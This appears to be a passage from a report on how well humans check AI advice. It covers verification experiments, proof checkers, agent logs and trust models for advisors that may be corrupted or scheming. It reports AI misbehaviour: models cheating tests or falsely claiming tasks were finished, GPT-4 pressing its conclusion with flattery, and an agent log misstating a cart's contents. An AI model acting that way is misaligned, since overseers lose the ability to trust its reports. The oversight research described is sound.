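For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 per question. Each participant answered 48 questions over several weeks, on much the same subjects as before. The advisor was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which got 36 of the 48 right.

Participants first moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and moved the slider again. After that they searched the web for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and using no other AI, and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of questions GPT-4 had suggested they research to check its answer.

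Participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total. Those without the list got 74% right and those with it got 73%. They would have got 75% by copying GPT-4 every time.

The participants rejected some of GPT-4's wrong answers, but they gained nothing overall. They averaged 74%, or about 35.5 correct answers out of 48, while someone who copied all of GPT-4's answers would have got 36. The average participant must therefore have rejected at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

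Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer increased between reading it and finishing their own research, even on the questions where GPT-4 was wrong. Over the whole procedure, it increased less for wrong answers than for right ones, so participants had some ability to tell the two apart. But a supervisor who finishes a check more confident in a wrong answer is arguably worse off than one who never checked, because she now believes she has verified it.

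These participants met the conditions of looking at the evidence and having time to act. Most failures occurred at the third of the five conditions, recognising that the evidence contradicted the advice. Cognitive forcing, which required everyone to record a judgement before seeing GPT-4's answer, did not prevent these failures. Participants recorded that judgement before doing any research, so they had little more than a guess to defend, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound study had listened to the recording before making theirs.

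### How the answer can steer the search

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits their existing beliefs. People can show this bias even when they work hard at their own research, whereas automation bias often leads them to do too little.

The advisor's answer can skew what the supervisor searches for and how she reads the results. Suppose GPT-4's answer is that a court would admit a second-hand statement under an exception to the rule against hearsay. She will probably look up the exceptions and may never search for reasons to exclude the statement. A wrong answer also usually contains several true claims, and each one she confirms can make the conclusion look better supported, even if the mistake lies elsewhere.

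The team presented a shorter version of the paper at the AAAI conference as *Confirmation Bias* (2026). It quotes participants who became more confident in wrong answers. One had researched a hearsay question, found several exceptions that seemed to apply, and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Another could not follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because it was right more often than not. That was reasonable, but the research had added nothing to what the participant knew at the start.

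Finding no contradiction supports an answer, but how strongly depends on how often a search would expose a mistake. In an invented example, an AI is right 75% of the time, and a 20-minute search turns up an apparent contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A careful researcher who finds no contradiction should raise her confidence in the answer from 75% to about 80%. If she finds one, she should lower it to 33%. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that they missed contradictions or gave too much weight to weak support.

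The experiment does not prove that seeing GPT-4's answer caused this. GPT-4 learned largely from internet text, so where it was wrong, the pages participants found may have been misleading too, in which case the web was not a fully independent check. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, especially on the 12 questions it got wrong.

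Ten extra people worked without the AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 participants with AI advice, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of those participants, and two others got 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. GPT-4 may have pulled people towards its own level of accuracy, which would help those who research poorly and hold back those who research well. This is only a possibility, because the group had just ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random.

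GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own work did not help either. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants who received the suggestions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as those who did not, and moved less towards its right ones. As with CORA's citations in the dermatology study, the advisor that made the error also influenced where people looked for it.

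The participants were mostly laypeople answering specialist questions, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker when answers are easier to evaluate. A surgeon might have rejected some of the answers about surgery in two minutes. But specialists can be in the same position as laypeople, for instance when they review AI-generated research that goes beyond their own knowledge.

### Whether people search when the advice is wrong

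Recchia's participants had to research every question, but in ordinary use people decide for themselves which answers to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Participants could visit any website, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited.

Some participants checked the chatbot's answers regardless of the question, while others trusted it by default. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, than on the answer itself. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style.

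People who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. People may search most on the questions they find hardest, so this does not show that searching is useless. But Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching online raised the probability that people rated a false or misleading article as true by 18–22%.

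Checking would take less time if people did it mainly when the AI was wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants with no information about the AI's uncertainty did not check significantly more often when it was wrong. Participants did better when the display showed how uncertain the AI was about its output, but they still reported searching the internet for only 51% of wrong answers, compared with 40% of right ones.

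### Going to the source or questioning the advisor

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure, as Steven Schwartz did about the *Varghese* case, is quicker than researching the answer. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees who tried this with GPT-4. They had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment, and the researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

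When the consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, it replied with more supporting statistics. If they pressed further, its replies included apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. Further challenges produced a wider range of arguments and appeals to its own credibility.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who tried to validate the output. Stephen Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it did not, GPT-4 may often have been giving more arguments for a reasonable choice, as a human analyst does when a client objects. Walsh also doesn't report how often the consultants gave in.

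Even so, the study illustrates why questioning is a weak check. Every new argument comes from the system whose answer is in doubt, so the consultant may learn only how well it can argue. The participants in Recchia's first study had a better method. The researchers warned them that the model tended to stay consistent with its earlier mistakes, and advised them to reset the conversation and ask again. This could expose a contradiction that would not appear in a single long argument. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the method would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

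The BCG researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports this advice with an experiment in which people judged whether AI-generated answers were accurate. The participants had the full source document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as those with the full document, and faster. People with the AI's explanation were also fast, but relied on it too much and were less accurate.

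The search tool ranked passages by the words they contained, so it did not argue for any answer. Checking the source still depends on the source being reliable. Choi, Ali and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Choice* (2026) that human accuracy drops sharply when the evidence has been manipulated.

### People who already knew the answer

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people talk to an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions. These participants did better than the model alone or people without it. Bowman's team suggested that they succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

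Recchia and colleagues, however, reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants who answered factual questions correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, people did best when they sent no messages. This suggests that many answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

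A person who answers the questions she knows and takes the model's answer on the rest can outscore both the model and herself working alone, without finding any mistakes by examining the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions with four options each, and the model gets 60% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. If she guessed on the other 70, she would score about 48. If she took the model's answers on them, she would score 30 + 42 = 72, which is 12 more than the model alone. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score 96.5, only 1.5 more than the model. If the model correctly answered every question she knew, she would add nothing.

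The reanalysis infers this strategy from the length of conversations, which is indirect evidence. Harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even when people question the model skilfully. The strategy also can't explain the other half of Bowman's results, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. They could not have known the answers beforehand, yet they still outperformed the model. Recchia and colleagues claim only that prior knowledge probably contributed to the success on factual questions.

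### What stronger models would change

The models in Recchia's experiments date from 2023. People who mostly accept an AI's advice would score higher with a current model because it is right more often. But they would probably catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. A stronger model's output is likely to contain fewer contradictions, support wrong answers with better arguments, and already reflect most of what the supervisor knows.

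Other studies have found similar results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a study by Engels and colleagues in which supervisors succeeded less often at four simulated oversight games as the system they supervised grew stronger. Recchia and colleagues also cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more with stronger AI advisors. The advisors argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate.

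For ordinary mistakes, a better model can more than make up for a weaker human check. Suppose an advisor gives 250 wrong answers in 1,000 and people catch 20% of them, so 200 get through. If its successor gives only 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and people catch 5% of them, 19 get through. Users are much safer, even though people now catch only one error. But greater ability does not by itself make tampering or misaligned aims rarer. If an attacker corrupted 250 of the stronger model's answers and people still caught 5%, about 237 would get through.

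## AI research findings that humans cannot easily confirm from the data

Specialists already knew the answers to the questions in Recchia's experiments. An AI that does research can produce results that nobody knew before, and a supervisor with the same data might never have reached them herself. She may still be able to check them, and in mathematics a computer program can do most of the checking.

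### What a proof checker leaves for people to check

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Each step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms, a definition or an earlier result. A program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. The kernel is ordinary software, not an AI model, so a persuasive but wrong argument has no effect on it, and it is about as independent of the AI as a check can be. Lean has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checks, so it is not infallible.

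People can accept a proof too long for anyone to read if a computer program such as Lean checks it. An internal Anthropic model took 11 days to write a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take a person about 150 days to read at one line a second without a break. The theorem itself is short, stating only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

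People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no numbers would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

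Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false.

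A reader can also assume that the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Google DeepMind warns readers of its own collection, *Formal Papers*, that people must still verify whether the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

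Experts can agree on what the code states but disagree about whether it matches the press release. OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a prize problem in mathematical physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, argues that the Lean code establishes a weaker kind of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless it comes with further properties. The critic objects to the announcement, not to the validity of the proof.

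### From a proved theorem to the safety of encryption

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model had found the results. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than any known method once they are large enough. One independent researcher who had read it in advance told NPR that the theory was a surprise (NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026)).

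Anthropic also published a Lean formalisation of the paper's main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Cryptographers had no such help in April 2024, when Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices. Experts took eight days to find the error in Chen's paper, a panellist recalls in TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*.

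The proof did not settle whether anyone's messages were at risk. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, assessed that risk. Anthropic had given several members the results two weeks before publication. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG concluded that the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best existing attacks on the standards, which are themselves far beyond practical reach.

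The theorem alone could have misled a reader on exactly this point. It says that the running time grows roughly as

n^(c · log n),

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and c is a number the theorem does not pin down. The standards use blocks of size 256. If c were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, few enough to cause alarm. But CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short for the smallest versions of the standards. Proofs of this kind describe how the cost grows as n grows, and the standards don't grow that way. They get stronger by adding blocks and keep each block at 256.

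Nobody can settle the matter by running the attack, because the quantum computers it needs do not exist. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits made this point to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The cryptographers also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need, so their assessment relied partly on AI. But the margin is so large that the estimate could be wrong by an enormous factor without changing the conclusion.

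It is harder to judge how far others will improve the attack. CIRG expects improvements soon but cannot say whether they will make the standards easier to break. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, thought it would take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards. In the meantime, the panel recommended combining two encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

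Anthropic also reported that it had looked for better attacks using ordinary computers and found none on any mainstream lattice system. Lean cannot check such a report. A failed search is reassuring only if the search was serious, which is why CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they tried and how much effort they spent. Knodel (2026) concludes more generally in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof "does not necessarily establish the security implications attributed to it".

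### Authors who do not understand their own papers

The lattice results went to specialists who could interpret them, but many AI results reach the public through authors who can't. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, gives this as a reason for its new rules. AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. The committee feared talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

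STOC 2027 requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. Each author may be listed on at most five submissions, and every submission needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work and what is new in it. Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI. Reviewers may use AI only to support their own judgement.

The video tests whether an author understands the result, not whether it is correct. An author can present a checked proof without knowing what it means, or understand her argument perfectly and still have made a mistake. But understanding matters because someone who knows the field can tell whether the formal statement is the interesting one or an easier, related one, which Lean doesn't check.

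STOC lists 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had predicted and about twice as many as in each of the previous two years, when there were about 800. If the committee's 99 members divided the videos among themselves, each would have about seven hours of viewing, which is manageable. Reading the papers would take far longer. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which the committee expects to be most useful when someone suspects that AI wrote a paper its authors do not understand. However, an author could read out a script that an AI had written. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the rules work.

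### Research that no program can check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a case where this could be especially dangerous. Under a popular plan for making very capable AI safe, AI agents would do a growing share of the safety research. Each generation of agents would help humans estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. If that probability looked high enough, developers would deploy the new agents and use them to help assess their successors.

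Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming. They worry that honest but mistaken research could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe.

Humans could have all the raw data from an AI safety project, including the code, the test results and readings from inside the model, and still be unable to confirm from it whether a powerful system would do serious harm. Developers cannot safely give the system the chance to do such harm and watch what it does, so they test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial scenario, and judge how much the result means. Experts can disagree about these judgements, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on them is systematically flawed, in which case an agent trained on those judgements will learn the flaws.

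Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument depends on AI mistakes being harder to find. One argument for this is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They would catch 100 errors and miss 100. If training removes errors at the same rates, 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones remain, and reviewers would catch 18 and miss 82.

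The number of errors reviewers find has fallen by 82%, so the AI looks much safer, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%. This supports the claim that the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. The effect does not by itself make the research worse, since slightly fewer errors get through than before. Undetected errors would increase only if training made the agents better at hiding mistakes or if the agents produced much more research. Bowkis and colleagues think both are possible, and add that a large increase in AI papers would put reviewers under pressure to hurry.

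Bowkis and colleagues present evidence of how often current models make errors, but not of how well hidden those errors are. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. The researchers acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that no human would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers might not think to check the file name. But strange mistakes can also be easy to notice. The *Varghese* opinion that ChatGPT invented was muddled enough to make a careful reader doubt it. This step is therefore weak on its own, but the previous one strengthens it, because training would tend to remove the most obvious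 mistakes first.

Safety arguments for very advanced AI might also rest on concepts that humans cannot follow. As with the Fermat proof, people can reasonably accept an argument too long for anyone to read if something reliable has checked it. Without a checker, developers could refuse to deploy a system whose safety case they did not understand. They would then know that they had failed to establish its safety, which Bowkis and colleagues treat as a separate and less deceptive kind of failure. The danger Bowkis and colleagues describe is that people accept the argument anyway, perhaps because the same agents have been right about everything simpler. Nobody knows yet whether making advanced AI safe will require such arguments.

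The claim that AI outputs share faults is the best supported. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in 10 million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is false and invalidates them all, the chance is at least one in 20. An overall assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if nobody had made a mistake in any individual paper.

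Human scientists share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves. Copies of one AI model probably share more assumptions, since they have the same weights, training data and habits. Physicists eventually corrected their mistake by experiment, but people might discover an error about a dangerous AI only after deploying it. This difference is crucial to the argument, but it applies mainly to future systems, because developers can still make mistakes about the safety of today's models and learn from them.

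### What might make the research easier to check

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to do such research reliably. One is to train them on tasks that humans can mark and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. For instance, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing new ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over unless they can mark the harder task.

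Another approach is scalable oversight, such as splitting a difficult question into easier ones or having two AIs debate it. Some of the easier questions would still need expert judgement. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties overlap, as they do when ten papers share a theory. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed mapping these overlaps explicitly, but they can map only the ones somebody has thought of.

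Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that humans could examine properly. A second agent would then try to predict the original research's conclusions from the condensed version, which would score higher the better those predictions were. This would save reviewers a lot of reading. But the score rewards faithfulness to the original conclusions, so if those were wrong, a high-scoring version would be wrong too. An agent could instead be asked to choose the most important papers, but, as Bowkis and colleagues recognise, people would then have to trust its choice.

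The most practical suggestion is to measure how well review works now. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also use questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, or recent research whose outcome the model has not seen. Since somebody would know the right answers, these experiments could show which kinds of error get past reviewers, but not how reviewers cope with findings that no human expert can evaluate.

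### Reading an agent's record of its work

Designers can also make review easier by having agents point out their important decisions, though Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a similar approach in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks on the web and records its plans, actions and screenshots.

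In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it did several everyday tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

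An agent's record can differ from the raw data. In one pizza order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant read the log and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained two.

Because participants found the full record long and repetitive, the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the second study. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart clearly shows a sensible plan, but the agent may have made its mistake in carrying out one step.

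The third study compared the existing display with a new one built around the checklist, with links from each item to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. The published averages make it possible to work out what lay behind those figures:

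| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to detect a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of the agent's errors with either display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. With the new display, people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident than people who correctly rejected one (4.82 versus 4.23).

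With so few participants, the differences in time and confidence are uncertain, and the true time saving could be zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the benefit of the better display. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday use.

The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

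Any of the participants could have done these tasks alone. A scientist reviewing an agent's research would have more expertise and more than five minutes, but she would also have a much longer record to check and might not be able to answer the research question herself. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." He could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete, and a better layout of the record would not solve that problem. A safety researcher has the same problem when an agent reports ten reassuring experiments, because she cannot learn from the record of those ten which other experiments the agent should have run.

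## When a supervisor should believe her own evidence over the advice

In the heart-sound study, physicians often reached the right answer and then gave it up because the AI disagreed. A supervisor has to decide without knowing the answer, and an advisor that contradicts her may well be right. Economists have worked out what she should do if the advisor might also be misleading her on purpose.

### Why extreme advice deserves less trust

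Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, model a person who has some private information and consults an advisor with information of its own. With probability α (alpha) the advisor reports truthfully, and otherwise it may send any message at all. The person cannot tell which kind of advisor she has, so she judges each way of using the advice by its worst case:

worst-case payoff = α × (average payoff if the advice is truthful) + (1 − α) × (average payoff if the advice is as damaging as possible).

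The best rule maximizes this figure. The second term covers faults and bad inputs as well as misaligned aims, because it reflects a person who is unwilling to guess how the advisor will fail.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every best rule amounts to a trust region, a set of reports that the person takes at face value and combines with her own evidence in the usual way. If a report falls outside the region, she treats it as the closest report inside, meaning the one she would lose least by acting on if the original report were true.

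One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs more tests. Half of all patients are ill, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the doctor and the AI each form a probability of illness that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100%. If α is 0.9, the trust region runs from about 24% to 76%. The doctor takes an AI report of 60% at face value but treats a report of 99% as 76%. She then skips the tests only if the probability she estimates from her own evidence is below 24%. If she had taken the 99% at face value, her own estimate would have had to be below 1%.

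The 76% figure is the share of patients who are ill among those given extreme reports. Out of 1,000 patients, a truthful AI reports a probability above 76% for about 215, and 88% of those are ill. A misleading AI does the most damage by sending high reports about patients it assesses as healthy. There are about 50 of these patients, and 25% of them are ill. The doctor cannot tell the two groups apart, and 76% of the combined 265 patients are ill. She can believe moderate reports because a misleading AI does more harm by sending extreme ones instead.

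Suppose a patient is healthy but a corrupted AI reports that he is almost certainly ill. Following her rule, the doctor overrules the AI in about 42% of such cases, compared with about 2% if she took a report of 99% at face value. On her own, she would judge 75% of healthy patients correctly. Even a perfectly rational doctor therefore does much worse with corrupted advice than she would alone. She accepts this because the same rule helps her more often when the advice is sound.

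### When the advice is worth having at all

With only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, the advice is worthless in the worst case unless α is above one half. An advisor that tells the truth half the time and the opposite the rest of the time conveys no information. Above one half, advice is certain to help only if any information, however slight, could improve the person's decision. When that holds and a truthful advisor's reports can take any value from 0 to 100%, the trust region widens steadily as α rises.

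The threshold for α can be higher when the decision is coarser. A person with only two options and no evidence of her own should generally either accept all the advice or ignore all of it. The threshold is then one half only if the expected losses from wrongly acting equal the expected gains from rightly acting. If the losses are 99 times as large, α has to exceed 99%. An officer who has only a warning screen and must decide whether to launch missiles is much closer to the 99-to-1 case.

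When there are more than two possible answers, an advisor can be right less than half the time and still point to the most likely one. In some cases it only has to be right more often than one divided by the number of answers. Suppose a plant has one of ten equally likely faults, and an advisor always identifies the right one but reports it only 20% of the time, otherwise naming a wrong one at random. The fault it names is still more than twice as likely as any other.

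Applying these results depends mainly on two assumptions. The supervisor must know α, which nobody has measured for a new AI system that might have misaligned aims. The advisor's errors must also be independent of hers once the truth is fixed. This fails if a radiologist and an AI read the same blurred scan, or if a misaligned AI can see which scans are ambiguous and lies only about those. Dworczak and Smolin point out that the person in their model would never want to show the advisor her private information.

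### A supervisor who is right four times in five

An invented example shows how little access to the data may achieve. There are two equally likely possibilities. The advisor always knows the truth and reports it with probability 0.9, and otherwise it reports the opposite. The supervisor's own reading of the data is right 80% of the time. In 1,000 decisions she can expect the following:

| | Truthful advice | Corrupted advice |
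|---|---|---|
| Her evidence agrees with the advice | 720 | 20 |
| Her evidence contradicts the advice | 180 | 80 |

If she always defers to the advice, she gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. If she overrides it whenever her evidence contradicts it, she corrects 80 errors but rejects 180 correct answers, and ends up with 800 right. Her best policy is to defer every time, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 but catches none of the corrupted advice. She sees her independent data contradict the advice in 80 of the 100 corrupted cases, but she is still right to follow it, because in any single disagreement the advice has a 69% chance of being correct.

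In this example, overriding the advice helps only if the supervisor's accuracy is higher than α. If α were 0.7, she should always follow her own evidence and the advisor would be useless to her, even though α is above one half. Her evidence comes in only one strength, so a weak advisor never changes what she should do, and the one-half threshold does not apply.

The table assumes that each piece of advice is corrupted independently of the rest. Often the whole system has either failed or not, which makes her data more useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system always gives false advice. If her evidence contradicts seven of its first ten recommendations, that chance rises to about 97%, and she should stop using it. To notice this she has to keep count, which few participants in the heart-sound study seem to have done. Counting would not reveal a system that gave false advice once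 in 100 decisions.

### Evidence strong enough to override

The supervisor can do better if she knows when her evidence is unusually good. Suppose that in 30% of cases the data are decisive, meaning that her reading is 99% accurate, and that in the rest she is right about 72% of the time, which keeps her overall accuracy at 80%. If she follows the data when they are decisive and the advisor otherwise, her guaranteed accuracy is

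0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.927.

She now catches about 30 of the 100 pieces of corrupted advice and wrongly rejects only about three correct ones. If a misaligned advisor could identify the decisive cases and gave false advice only in the others, her accuracy would still be 0.927, but she would catch none of the false advice.

The gain also depends on her judging her own evidence correctly. If her evidence is right in only 85% of the cases she considers decisive, her guarantee falls to 0.885, and she would do better never to override the advice.

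Peng, Garg and Kleinberg show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that the problem is even harder when errors are not independent. They consider people and algorithms whose stated probabilities are accurate on average, so that things they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Any fixed rule for combining their probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate of them. The only exceptions are rules that always defer to the same party unless another is completely certain.

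Being 99% sure is not enough reason for a supervisor to overrule the AI. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure in each of 1,000 cases and wrong in ten of them. If the AI disagrees with her in only 12 cases, including all ten of her errors, she is wrong in most of the disagreements and should follow the AI when they disagree. In the example above, independence rules this out, and she would be right in about 92% of the disagreements where her data are decisive. Where independence is doubtful, an organisation that eventually learns the correct answers can count who was right in past disagreements.

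Dworczak and Smolin conclude that people should fix such rules in advance instead of deciding case by case how much to trust the AI. For example, an extreme recommendation could automatically lead to a second test or a second reader, with a human making the final decision. A law firm could decide beforehand to remove from a brief any citation missing from a complete database, regardless of the chatbot's output.

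### What a check is worth

So far the supervisor has read the data for free. In practice she needs a reason to spend time on them. Suppose the advisor is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, an error costs $10,000, and a check reveals 60% of errors. A check is then worth

0.001 × $10,000 × 0.60 = $6.

A lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour could spend 72 seconds on a check worth $6. That is long enough to look up a citation, which takes a minute, but not to read the case, which takes ten. If the advisor improved to one error in 10,000, the check would be worth 60 cents. The 60% in this calculation has to be the share of errors she recognises, which can't be measured from a log of the files she opened. The calculation also gives a rough idea of how much checking is reasonable, and so of when Parasuraman and Manzey would call a supervisor complacent.

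Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi work out a fuller version in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026). A worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. If she finds an error, she has to redo the task, which takes time and may go wrong. If redoing it costs $500 and succeeds 90% of the time, the value of the check falls from $6 to $5.10.

Researchers have proved that tiny differences in how well workers detect errors can lead to completely different behaviour, even if nobody is biased. In the simpler calculation, if a check costs $5.50, a worker who detects 60% of errors should check every time, while one who detects 54% should never check. The worker's interests can also differ from her employer's. If the worker who detects 60% of errors bears only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss, the check is worth 60 cents to her and $6 overall. An employer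 who wants her to check has to pay for her time or make her bear more of the loss.

### Failures that come together or are deliberate

The $6 figure applies when errors occur separately, so a check can save only the decision it examines. Suppose instead a company makes a million decisions a year with AI advice, and a faulty update corrupts 1,000 of them in a row. The average error rate is still one in 1,000. If staff check a random 5% of decisions and recognise 60% of the errors they check, they will catch the first one after about 33 wrong decisions. If they then switch the system off, they prevent about 967 more errors, which would have cost $9.7 million. That makes each of the year's 50,000 checks worth about $190.

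Doubling the checks to 10% would reveal the failure about 17 decisions sooner, so the extra 50,000 checks would be worth only about $3 each. A small random sample can therefore be well worth its cost even where checking everything is a waste. But this assumes that staff take one error as a sign that the system may have failed, and that they have a 60% chance of recognising each error. If they always recognise some kinds of failure and never recognise others, they will never catch some faulty updates, however many decisions they check.

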